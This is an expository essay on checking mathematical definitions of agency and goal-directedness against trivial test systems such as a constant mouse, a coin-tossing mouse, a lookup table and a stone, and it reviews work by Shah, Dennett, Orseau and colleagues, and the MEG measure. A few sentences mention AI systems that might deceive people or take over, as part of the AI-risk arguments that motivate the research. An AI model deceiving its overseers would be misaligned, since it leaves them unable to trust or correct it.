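# Testing definitions of agency and alignment on constant, random, lookup-table and actionless systems

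## The four test systems and what makes a definition vacuous

AI safety researchers have tried to define agency, goal-directedness and corrigibility mathematically. Roughly, a system has agency if it acts on the world rather than only being affected by it. It is goal-directed if its actions serve some end, and an AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals, so a definition that distinguished these systems from others would help researchers test real models and prove theorems about them.

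Definitions of agency and alignment are easy to write down but hard to get right. A quick way to check one for mistakes is to apply it to four systems so simple that nobody needs a theory to understand them: one that always does the same thing, one that acts at random, one that reads its answers from a table, and one that cannot act at all. These four systems make up the battery, and the result a definition gives for each system is called its verdict.

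### Policies and utility functions

Formal work on agency usually models a system as receiving an observation from its surroundings and returning an action at each discrete step. The history is the record of observations and actions so far. A policy maps each observation or history to an action or a probability distribution over actions. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes history-dependent policies, which may use the entire history, from Markov policies, which use only the latest observation. A policy is deterministic if it always assigns all the probability to a single action, and stochastic otherwise.

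Knowing a system's policy means knowing much more than what the system happened to do. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. Real observers rarely know this much, and a short record can mislead them even about very simple behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018) tabulated the moves from an experiment with random behaviour. One situation came up fifteen times, and the counts for up, down, left and right were 2, 2, 3 and 8. Someone who saw only those fifteen moves might well suspect a preference for moving right, which knowing the policy would rule out.

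A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or histories, with higher numbers for more preferred ones. When chance affects the outcome, the expected utility is the sum of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. A policy is optimal for a utility function if no other available policy has a higher expected utility, so calling a policy "optimal" is meaningful only once a utility function has been chosen.

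### A mouse, some cheese and a stone

One small example can illustrate all of this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses it to introduce maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how much better than chance one can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. A mouse starts in the centre of a grid and sees a block of cheese on the left or on the right, with equal probability. It moves left or right, and then either has the cheese or does not.

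With two observations and two actions there are 2² = 4 deterministic policies.

| Policy | Move when the cheese is on the left | Move when the cheese is on the right | How often the mouse gets the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left | half the time |
| Always right | right | right | half the time |
| Cheese-seeking | left | right | always |
| Cheese-avoiding | right | left | never |

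Always-left and always-right are the two constant policies. They make up half of the deterministic policies only because the example is so small. In general, *m* actions and *n* observations allow *mⁿ* deterministic policies, of which only *m* are constant. With four actions and ten observations, four of the 1,048,576 deterministic policies are constant.

Two numbers describe any policy for the mouse, including stochastic ones. Let *p* be the probability that it moves left when the cheese is on the left, and *q* the probability that it moves left when the cheese is on the right. Each policy is then a point in the unit square. The four deterministic policies are at the corners, and the uniformly random policy, with *p* = *q* = ½, is at the center. The mouse gets the cheese with probability (*p* + 1 − *q*)/2.

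On the diagonal where *p* equals *q*, the mouse's movements do not depend on the cheese, and this probability is always ½. Both constant mice and the uniformly random mouse lie on that diagonal. Any definition that depends only on how often the mouse succeeds therefore gives the same result for all three, even though their movements look different.

### The four systems, exactly

A constant policy takes the same action whatever it observes, so whether a policy is constant depends on how the actions are named. MacDermott and colleagues describe the mouse's choice in one sentence as moving towards the cheese or away from it, and in another as moving left or right. If the actions are "towards" and "away", a mouse that always seeks the cheese has a constant policy, while a mouse that always goes left has a policy that responds to what it observes. Here the mouse's actions are left and right.

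A uniformly random policy draws a new action at every step, giving each available action equal probability. People also use "random policy" to mean a deterministic policy that was chosen at random. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin once for each observation, writes the results in a table, and has the mouse follow that table from then on. This procedure picks each of the four deterministic policies with probability ¼, so it produces the cheese-seeker a quarter of the time.

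Ten trials with the cheese on the left will nearly always be enough to tell the two mice apart. The mouse with the fixed table makes the same move ten times, while the uniformly random mouse does so with probability 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Telling them apart is harder if the experimenter fills in a separate random entry for every possible history, because then no entry is used twice in one run. An observer would have to restart the mouse and give it the same inputs again. McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who can do this, so the two mice have different policies even when they can't be told apart in any single run.

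A lookup table stores an output for each input and returns it when that input occurs. The mouse needs two entries. If the input is the whole sequence of observations so far, and each step has two possible observations, a table covering every sequence of up to 20 steps needs 2,097,150 entries. "Constant" and "uniformly random" describe policies, whereas a lookup table is a mechanism for carrying one out. A table can implement any deterministic policy over finitely many histories, including both always-left and cheese-seeking, so the systems in the battery overlap.

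An actionless system has no actions, or only one possible action. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, replace the mouse with a stone. They point out that because the stone cannot move in any direction, random behaviour becomes indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. By the counting rule above, a stone with the single action "stay" has 1ⁿ = 1 deterministic policy and no stochastic ones. That policy is constant and optimal for every utility function. It is also uniformly random, because the only action gets all the probability. If the stone has no actions, there is no policy to assess. The modeller decides which description to use, since the stone is the same in both cases.

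A system can also become actionless while it is running. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives each action a cost and counts only the actions that fit within the system's current budget. A machine with a hundred commands, each with a nonzero cost, therefore has no actions once its budget runs out, just like a stone.

### Behavioural and structural definitions

The lookup table is one of the test systems because some definitions are behavioural and others are structural. Behavioural definitions depend only on how a system's outputs respond to its inputs, while structural definitions depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it searches through possible plans or uses a world model (an internal representation for predicting what will happen).

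Two mice always find the cheese. One uses a two-line table, while the other represents where the cheese is, works out where each move would lead, and picks the better one. In this example, a behavioural definition is a function on the square, and both mice sit at the same corner, so it has to classify them the same way. A structural definition can accept the planner and reject the mouse with the table.

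Rajcic and Søgaard call the structural kind "mechanistic". Their example is work by Xu and Rivera, who train classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure is behavioural, grant that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm might reveal which features of the world it pursues, and that this finding might still hold when circumstances change. In 2024, however, they judged the behavioural approach more tractable. McGregor and colleagues use "mechanistic description" differently, to mean internal states that a theorist posits to explain outward behaviour, and they discuss it alongside a goal-based description of the same behaviour.

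### Definitions that accept too much or too little

A definition is vacuous if it excludes nothing, or almost nothing, that its author meant it to exclude. The standard example is "An agent is anything that maximises some utility function". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. A definition of "agent" that accepts every stone has probably failed, but a definition of "physical object" is meant to accept them.

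Vacuity comes in degrees, as two results from McGregor and colleagues show. They ask whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some combination of a goal and an environment the system might believe it is in. The goal is an event, and acting optimally means maximising the probability that the event happens at least once. Every system passes this test at least trivially, because all policies are equally good when the goal is an event whose probability no action can change.

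McGregor and colleagues then ask which systems a description of this kind can specify uniquely, and the answer is exactly the deterministic ones. This second condition excludes the uniformly random mouse, but the always-left and always-right systems pass along with the cheese-seeker and the one-action stone. It would therefore be close to empty as a definition of goal-directedness meant to exclude systems that ignore their surroundings. They do not propose it for that purpose. They treat the goal-based view as a perspective that an observer may take, so it is not a problem for them that the view is always available.

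The opposite failure is a definition that accepts nothing, usually because someone has accidentally combined conditions that no system can meet together. A requirement that an agent's policy be optimal for every utility function at once comes close to this. It excludes every mouse, because what is best for a mouse that likes cheese is worst for one that hates it. But it accepts the one-action stone, for the reason given above, which is easy to miss without running the check. A definition that accepted nothing would reject all four trivial systems, so it could look strict when it is actually vacuous. Detecting this failure requires a positive control, which is a system that a good definition should accept. For goal-directedness, the cheese-seeking mouse is the natural candidate.

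### Qualifying, scoring zero and having no verdict

Some definitions are binary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from one in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adaptively selects its outputs based on its inputs to pursue that goal. Other definitions produce a number, and a low number takes some care to interpret.

Orseau, McGregor and Legg compute the probability that a system is an "agent", which pursues goals, rather than a "device", which responds mechanically to its inputs. A probability near zero is evidence that the system is a device, since it means the mechanical account explains the behaviour much better. Zero on the MEG scale is a weaker finding, because it means only that supposing a goal doesn't help predict the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not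 necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard take this further with the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. The mouse's MEG with respect to cheese is zero, but no behaviour in that grid could score higher. In their view, the result does not show that the mouse lacks goal-directedness, since every possible behaviour comes out equally goal-directed towards the cheese. A zero does seem to mean something different when higher scores are possible than when every behaviour must score zero.

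A definition can also be undefined for some systems. Suppose someone measures goal-directedness as the fraction of the achievable improvement that a system achieves. This is its expected utility minus the worst possible, divided by the best possible minus the worst. For a stone with one action, the best and the worst are equal, so the formula gives 0/0. Authors often set the value to 0 or 1 by convention in such cases, which settles whether the stone counts as goal-directed without any argument.

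Empowerment, the measure that Tsiokos uses, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a system's choice of actions can transmit to some later feature of the world. If the system has only one action, its choice carries no information, so empowerment is exactly zero however far ahead one looks. Removing that action leaves the definition with no inputs, so empowerment is undefined unless somebody adds a rule for the case.

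### Why use systems this simple

An odd result from applying a definition to a large language model can have many causes. The researchers may have sampled too little of the model's behaviour or approximated a quantity they could not compute, or the model may really have the surprising property. These explanations don't apply to the always-left mouse. Its whole policy can be stated in four words, one can often work out the result by hand, and no hidden facts about the mouse could later justify a strange answer, so any surprising result is due to the definition.

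However, a definition is always applied to someone's model of a system, rather than to the system directly, and the model can be wrong. Tsiokos, who includes trivial cases to catch false positives, shows this with a system that chooses nothing because an external schedule drives it. Its empowerment is 0 under the correct model, but 1 bit if the modeller wrongly treats the schedule as the system's own action. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the broader claim that whether something like a thermostat has agency always depends on the choice of a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments about how to assess the conditions for agency. One can accept Tsiokos's example without accepting this broader claim. In practice, whoever runs the battery has to write down what counts as an observation and what counts as an action before looking at the result.

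Surprise also depends on what the tester expected. McGregor and colleagues note that some authors count thermostats as agents while others explicitly refuse to. The two sides disagree even though both understand how a thermostat works.

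## How the check is used when supervising theoretical work

A student can spend months proving theorems from a faulty definition of agency without any warning like the crash that often reveals a bug in a program. The theorems may all be valid, because no step of a proof depends on whether the definition fits what people mean by an agent. The supervisor therefore has to catch the mistake by some means other than checking the proofs.

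In most sciences, experiments provide an outside check on ideas, but some theorists don't run any. Alex Altair runs a fellowship in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. In *Agent foundations*, he says that he studies a real phenomenon using almost entirely mathematical methods, and that he sees a request for an experiment much as he would see a request for a soldered prototype. The closest he comes to an outside check is looking for earlier papers on an idea or discussing it with other researchers.

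### Known cases in place of data

A 2021 literature review on goal-directedness credits Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, with the view that intuitions play the part in philosophy that experimental data play in science, so a definition should mostly agree with them in simple and obvious cases. The reviewers add that a theorist may still reject an intuition if the theory is well grounded in most of the others.

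*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, which came out of conversations with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies a similar idea to designing algorithms. The researcher first decides what should happen in a few realistic cases, and then in cases simple enough to work through by hand. The researcher then writes a general algorithm and looks for examples where it fails. The few settled cases are the "final arbiter" of success, and the researcher can remain unsure about most of the others. Someone testing a definition can work the same way, using expected verdicts instead of desired outcomes.

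One commenter replied to Altair that this kind of work needs real experiments, since humans and current AI models are both available to test and there is little reason to trust a theory of agency that yields no conclusions about either. The battery doesn't resolve that objection, because it compares a definition with what the tester already believes about stones and coin-tossing mice. This can show that a definition fails to capture what its author meant, but not whether the intended concept was worth defining.

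Those beliefs may also vary between testers. The philosopher Fedyk describes an argument from experimental philosophers that non-philosophers often don't share philosophers' intuitions, and that their intuitions vary with seemingly irrelevant factors such as socio-economic status. Such factors probably don't affect views about a stone, but this is less clear for the always-left mouse. A supervisor should therefore ask for each expected verdict and the reason behind it.

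### Five tests for a definition of goal-directedness

The 2021 reviewers gathered intuitions from AI safety, philosophy and neuroscience, and turned them into five tests for "falsifying" a proposed definition:

1. **Goals.** The possible goals cannot be the set of all utility functions. They must be a narrower set, or something different, such as goals expressed in the system's own concepts.
2. **Explanation.** The definition should come with a way to explain systems by their goals. The more goal-directed a system is, the better this explanation should predict its behaviour compared with a purely mechanical one.
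3. **Generalisation.** More goal-directed systems should adapt their behaviour better when their environment changes.
4. **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems should have goals that cover longer timescales.
5. **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to achieve its goal, but more goal-directed systems should pursue their goals more efficiently.

The test on goals checks directly for vacuity. The others mostly concern how goal-directedness should rise or fall from one system to another, so a tester needs systems to compare, and the battery provides obvious candidates for the bottom of the scale. For example, a constant policy never adapts, so under the generalisation test it should probably score below the cheese-seeking mouse. The competence test is harder to apply to this pair, because a mouse that always goes left is inefficient at getting cheese but perfectly efficient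 at going left, and the test doesn't specify which goal to use.

The reviewers used the five tests more to score definitions than to reject them outright. They named Kosoy's formal definition as one of the two most promising proposals, even though it does not mention long-term consequences. They also said they did not necessarily share all the intuitions they had collected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that tests should come from what people seem to say in the literature. He preferred to look for a definition under which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense, and to conclude that the arguments are wrong if there isn't one. A supervisor who agrees with him would write down the expected verdict for the always-left mouse, for example, by asking whether a system like that could be dangerous in the way the arguments describe, and would give much less weight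 to everyday usage of the word "goal".

### Running the check

The student first fixes what counts as an observation and an action, then writes down the expected verdict for each of the four systems and for a positive control. Both steps must come before any calculation, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result.

Next, the student works out the verdict for all four systems, even if the first one looks wrong, because the pattern of mistakes often reveals the cause. A definition that accepts the always-left mouse and the one-action stone but rejects the coin-tossing mouse is probably detecting determinism. The student can also model the same situation in two ways, such as the stone with one action and with none, and check whether the answers agree. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* recommends doing this for toy examples in general.

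That essay also warns that a complicated algorithm may do well only because a simple rule would have solved every example the researcher considered. For the battery, that rule is "reject everything", which fails the positive control.

The four systems are mostly negative examples, cases that the student expects the definition to reject. *Do you ask for examples*, by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, illustrates the value of negative examples with a blind date. Someone who wants to know a friend's taste can learn more by naming a person the friend would probably turn down than by naming another close match. The piece also quotes a story in which a listener pictures a ball while mathematicians state the conditions of a theorem. The ball changes colour and grows hair as they add conditions, and if the theorem doesn't hold for the hairy green ball, the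 listener says the theorem is false.

When a definition gives an unexpected verdict, the student can revise the definition, restrict its scope, or accept the verdict and give a reason. Mathematicians face similar choices when they meet a counterexample. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described these choices in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), using Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces) as his main example. According to the formula, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

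One way to save the formula is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another, exception-barring, is to claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no holes or dents. A third, monster-adjustment, is to describe the troublesome solid differently. For example, one star-shaped solid has 12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces if each face is a five-pointed star, so the total is −6. If we count its surface as 60 triangles instead, it has 32 vertices and 90 edges, and the total is 2.

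Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, in which the mathematician finds the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample. The classic proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, so "can be stretched flat after losing a face" becomes a condition of the theorem. The mathematician now knows why the hollow cube was a problem and can recognise other solids with the same fault.

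Revising a definition resembles lemma-incorporation if the student has found the clause that made the definition cover the stone. If the student just adds "and is not a stone", the revision is monster-barring. Restricting the scope is exception-barring. Accepting an odd verdict has no exact counterpart, because a definition can't be false in the way Euler's formula is false for the hollow cube. The student can keep the definition and change the expectation. This may be right, but it is also the easiest way to avoid learning anything from the test, so the supervisor should ask for the reason in writing.

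### An illustration: one session, three drafts

The following supervision session is invented. A mouse visits 1,000 numbered rooms, once each. In each room it sees the room number and whether the cheese is on the left or the right, so there are 2,000 possible observations. The two sides are equally likely. The mouse then moves left or right, and eats the cheese if it picked the correct side. Its policy may depend only on what it sees in the current room.

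The test systems are the always-left mouse, a mouse that tosses a coin in every room, a mouse that looks up its moves in a table of 2,000 earlier coin tosses (one for each observation), and the one-action stone. The cheese-seeking mouse is the positive control. The student expects the definition to accept the cheese-seeker and reject the other four.

Draft one is the standard vacuous definition: "An agent is a system whose policy maximises some utility function."

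| System | Expected | Verdict | A utility function that its policy maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | no | yes | the number of moves to the left |
| Coin-tossing | no | yes | 0 whatever happens |
| Coin-filled table | no | yes | the number of moves that match the table |
| Stone | no | yes | any function at all |
| Cheese-seeker | yes | yes | the number of cheeses eaten |

The student blames utility functions built to fit a single system, like the one for the lookup table, which has to contain the whole table. The second draft therefore reads: "An agent is a system whose policy maximises some simple utility function." By "simple" the student means that a program shorter than 500 bits can compute the function.

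The supervisor asks for the calculation, which shows that none of the verdicts has changed. The function that always gives 0 is about as simple as a function can be, and every policy maximises it. To fix this, the student rules out ties by requiring a policy to do strictly better than every other available policy.

| System | Expected | Draft two as written | Draft two without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
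| Always left | no | yes | yes |
| Coin-tossing | no | yes | no |
| Coin-filled table | no | yes | almost certainly no |
| Stone | no | yes | yes |
| Cheese-seeker | yes | yes | yes |

The coin-tossing mouse now fails for every utility function, just as it fails McGregor and colleagues' uniqueness condition. Its expected utility is the average over all deterministic policies, and at least one of them must match or beat that average.

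Fewer than one in 2¹⁵⁰⁰ of the possible tables can pass. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in the table, but fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ utility functions can be written as programs shorter than 500 bits, and each can have at most one policy that beats all the others. A table that happened to contain the cheese-seeking moves would pass, because this definition depends only on behaviour. The stone also passes, because it has no other policies to beat.

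The remaining case is the always-left mouse. The student objects that "the number of moves to the left" is about the mouse, not anything it might want, and writes draft three: "An agent is a system whose policy maximises some simple utility function about the world outside the system." The student keeps the ban on ties. In these rooms, the world outside the mouse is the cheese.

The supervisor shows that this does not work by proposing a new utility function that mentions only cheese. It counts the rooms where a left-hand cheese has gone or a right-hand cheese remains. This count equals the number of moves to the left, so the always-left mouse maximises it and no other policy scores as high. The mouse's moves leave traces in the world, so a utility function about the world can still reward particular moves.

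The student could allow only functions of the total amount of cheese left at the end, and the always-left mouse would then fail. A mouse can reach any total by eating the cheese in the right number of rooms, but the always-left mouse's total depends on chance. It could be optimal only for a function that values every total equally, and every policy would be optimal for that function.

| System | Expected | Draft three, any fact about the cheese | Draft three, total cheese only |
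|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | no | yes | no |
| Coin-tossing | no | no | no |
| Coin-filled table | no | almost certainly no | almost certainly no |
| Stone | no | yes | yes |
| Cheese-seeker | yes | yes | yes |

The last column looks nearly perfect because the student wrote cheese into the definition. If the rooms also contained water, a mouse that always found the water would fail the definition. The student used only one positive control, which was too few to reveal this problem.

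The student goes back to allowing any fact about the cheese. For the stone, the student restricts the definition to systems with at least two available policies. For the always-left mouse, the student accepts the verdict because the mouse reliably brings about a particular arrangement of cheese, and the definition wasn't meant to judge whether anybody would want that arrangement. The supervisor might not be satisfied with this. The alignment researchers Rohin Shah and Michele Campolo have discussed whether always doing the same thing can count as a goal.

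### Test cases in researchers' own habits

Published advice from mentors mostly concerns test cases in general and leaves the choice of cases to the researcher. Some researchers have favourites. As a rule of thumb, one commenter on the forum LessWrong judges definitions of agency by whether they would make a black hole an agent. The commenter was replying to someone who had defined an agent as something that maintains a boundary between its inside and its surroundings. That person had already excluded rocks, arguing that a rock is all boundary and has no interior in the relevant sense. The commenter found this hard to interpret, but suspected that a black hole would count as an agent, and noted that black holes also tend to meet definitions based on optimisation or compression.

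The commenter left open whether such results show a fault in the definitions, a fault in people's intuitions, or something special about black holes. The proposer accepted the odd verdict, replying that a black hole might be an agent whose actions are all internal, but admitted that this was speculation. A stone is easier to learn from, because fewer people would be tempted to change their minds about whether it is an agent.

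Lookup tables came up often in discussions connected with Altair's fellowship. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, which Alfred Harwood wrote during the fellowship, describes them as a useful counterexample for anyone inferring agent-like structure from agent-like behaviour. The example also led Harwood to prove a lower bound on the length of a program that works by looking up its answers.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives more general advice in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (johnswentworth, 2022). He recalls that he began his work on abstraction with some examples and an intuitive story, and spent most of his effort finding a formal version that matched all the examples. He also warns that some people formalise too early. A commenter added that researchers can become attached to a neat formalisation and stop noticing what it leaves out. Testing a definition on the four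 systems only partly protects against this, because a neat definition can get all four right and still leave out most of what matters about agency.

Another common exercise is the Builder/Breaker game, in which one person proposes a solution and another tries to break it. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* extends the game from concrete proposals to unclear concepts, and treats it as cooperative. A helpful counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. The all-zeros function does this well, since it defeats every definition that requires only some utility function and allows ties. One reader complained that the game pushes people into a small, contorted range of solutions because they keep working around dangers that may not be real. A student who patches a definition separately for each test system could have a similar problem.

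In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, TsviBT (2025) tells researchers to play this game perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. But he suggests that beginners try to break complete proposals for safe AI, because people who work only on components don't learn to notice when a proposal has merely moved the difficulty elsewhere. He also advises mentors to keep their guidance abstract, so that motivated students find their own ways of thinking. Asking "What does your definition give for a stone?" seems compatible with that advice if the supervisor lets the student work out how to fix the definition.

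There is some reason to reuse the same few cases. *Knowledge Claims can be Tested* contrasts two people writing about paternalism. Roger returned repeatedly to seven main cases, which let him compare different positions in the literature and examine the concept itself. Janet used twenty-four and rarely considered one more than once. This compares only two writers, but it illustrates how a fixed set of cases lets a supervisor compare this month's definition with last month's.

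No study appears to have measured whether testing definitions this way improves research. Altair's *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* lists forum posts and a website as the main external outcomes, and any improvement in the fellows' research ability as a less visible one. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth calls the methods he tried on trainees in 2022 his "current best guesses" at how to produce strong researchers. TsviBT says he has mentored a number of people on the hard parts of alignment, "with unknown success".

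## Four views on how the test systems should be classified

Two researchers can run the battery on the same definition, get the same four verdicts, and still disagree about whether the definition passed, often because they want it for different purposes. Someone who needs a premise for an argument about dangerous AI has a strong reason to want a definition that excludes stones, while someone who only wants good predictions may accept one that gives a stone a very low score.

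### A definition must exclude all four

One argument for worrying about advanced AI starts from expected utility theory. For anyone who breaks the theory's rules, there is another strategy that never does worse and sometimes does better. A superintelligent system presumably wouldn't make mistakes that humans could notice, so it should look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Many people think such maximisers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong.

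Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that any behaviour can look like utility maximisation. One can always tailor a utility function to a deterministic policy, as the student's first draft allowed, by assigning 1 to each action the policy would take and 0 to any other. Expected utility theory constrains preferences over gambles between outcomes, but Shah thinks it has few interesting implications when each outcome is an entire history of the universe.

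He gives three examples of expected-utility maximisers that he doesn't consider goal-directed. The first is a robot that constantly twitches, the second always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A", and the third is a lookup table that lists an action, chosen by coin flip, for every history. If maximising expected utility were enough to make a system dangerous, all three would be dangerous.

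Shah also doubts that small errors in a utility function are always serious. Suppose a function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The worst result of this error is a stubbed toe. The usual warnings concern errors about high-level concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah thinks functions with errors like these are a very particular subset of utility functions, and that they all lead to goal-directed behaviour.

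Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its twitching. He wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but points out that relying on this makes the argument depend on what people choose to build rather than on intelligence alone.

Shah's positive proposal is less exact. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. A tic-tac-toe program that searches for the best move will adapt if the rules change so that three in a row loses, but one that reads the same moves from a table will not. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but he says he doesn't know how to draw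 this line in theory, so he has no definition that gives the classifications he wants.

### Any system can be interpreted as having a goal

In *True believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes two opposing views of what it takes to have a belief. Realists think that whether someone has a particular belief is an objective matter of what is inside the person, like whether they have a particular virus. Interpretationists think it is more like whether someone has style or talent.

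Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. He calls this method the intentional stance. The alternatives are the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and the design stance, which uses what a thing was built to do. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, says that we adopt the intentional stance all the time "because it works".

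Dennett doesn't treat goals as a matter of taste. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that some patterns in human affairs persist despite physical disturbances, and that we describe these patterns in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. An observer who knew only physics couldn't explain why our predictions about people succeed.

*Agents and Devices* applies the idea to three of Dennett's examples:

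- **A falling stone.** "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do.
- **A thermostat.** "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so this is a borderline case.
- **A game-playing computer.** AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

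The Go network matters for the battery because it is purely reactive, like a lookup table, and still strongly invites the intentional stance.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule than Dennett's, a "unity condition" under which a goal should unite behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and "it wants food" unites them. A thermostat closes one switch by one mechanism, so it probably doesn't warrant an explanation in terms of goals.

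Ronny Fernandez used similar reasoning to answer Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, published in December 2019. He accepts that everything maximises some utility function, but thinks the important question is whether modelling a system that way is a good idea. It can be a good idea because it saves time, as when someone predicts a chess program's move by asking what would win instead of working through its code by hand. It might also compress the behaviour, so that the shortest program that predicts the system models it as a maximiser.

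The twitching robot fails the compression test. One Python program could print "twitch" repeatedly, while another could model the whole world and choose the action that best produces the consequences of twitching. The second program is longer but predicts nothing more. Fernandez compares a utility function made to fit the twitching to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

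Description length depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing languages alters the comparison by at most a constant. This bound is much less useful for the battery than for a complicated system, because the constant could easily be larger than the whole program that prints "twitch".

Shah replied that the proposal is a reasonable account of what people mean by a goal but "proves too much" as an argument about risk. Many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but that doesn't make the laptops likely to take over. One commenter answered that the definition is also supposed to cover mice, which aren't dangerous either, and that danger grows with the optimisation power in our best model of the system. Another doubted that the definition would help in practice. To find out whether a maximiser is the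 best model of a proposed AI, we would have to work out how the AI behaves, and by then we could probably see directly whether it would deceive us.

### Calculating whether something is an agent or a device

Orseau, McGregor and Legg turn Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They start with equal odds that a system is an agent or a device, and then observe a trajectory, which is a sequence of inputs and outputs. Let *G* be the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed outputs, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand, and let *D* be the same average for the device descriptions. Bayes' rule then gives

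P(agent | trajectory) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

The test uses a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right. A device chooses the triangle's next move using only its last move and what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). This gives 4 × 6 = 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The method also allows for devices that sometimes depart from their rule.

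An agent has one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The method averages over all values of ε, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect.

The table shows how badly each explanation fits each trajectory, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the trajectory's moves. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

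| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Towards magenta, then changing to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
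| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the moves about *e*⁶·⁸⁵, or 940, times as probable under the agent explanation. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as agency, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The trajectory that changes direction counts only if the method lets agents switch goals. Otherwise the agent score is 92.14, and the device explanation scores better.

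The value of 0.08 makes the random result look more decisive than it is. The method only chooses the better of two explanations, agent or device, and both fit poorly here. Giving all four moves equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either.

The formulas also give an odd result for a system that always moves left. Suppose it makes 25 moves through empty cells, straight towards a balloon. Heading for that balloon explains the moves with probability 1/26, or 1/104 after allowing for the four possible goals. The device explanation gives them a probability of 1/3,276, because the system's preferred move also has to be inferred from the moves themselves. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore about 0.97. If all the balloons were directly behind it, the same 25 moves would reduce that probability to less than one in a billion. The same constant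 policy can therefore be classified either way, because the calculation depends on where the moves are made.

In the general version of the method, shorter descriptions get more weight. Any agent can also be described as a device by adding an interpreter that works out the best actions for a goal, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount. This limits how strongly the method can favor the agent explanation. Orseau, McGregor and Legg consider also penalizing devices for computing time, but warn that everything might then look like an agent, and suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. They call the resulting probability subjective.

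### Measuring how much a goal helps

MEG, the score that MacDermott and colleagues propose, also follows Dennett but uses random guessing as its baseline.

The first step is to work out what pursuing a utility function *U* would look like at every level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy can achieve, MEG takes the most random policy that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. These are the maximum entropy policies for *U*. The score of a policy π is

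MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π′(decision | observation) − ln(1/*n*) ) ].

The maximum is over all the maximum entropy policies π′, the sum is over decisions, and *n* is the number of options in each decision. The expectation E averages over what happens when the system follows π.

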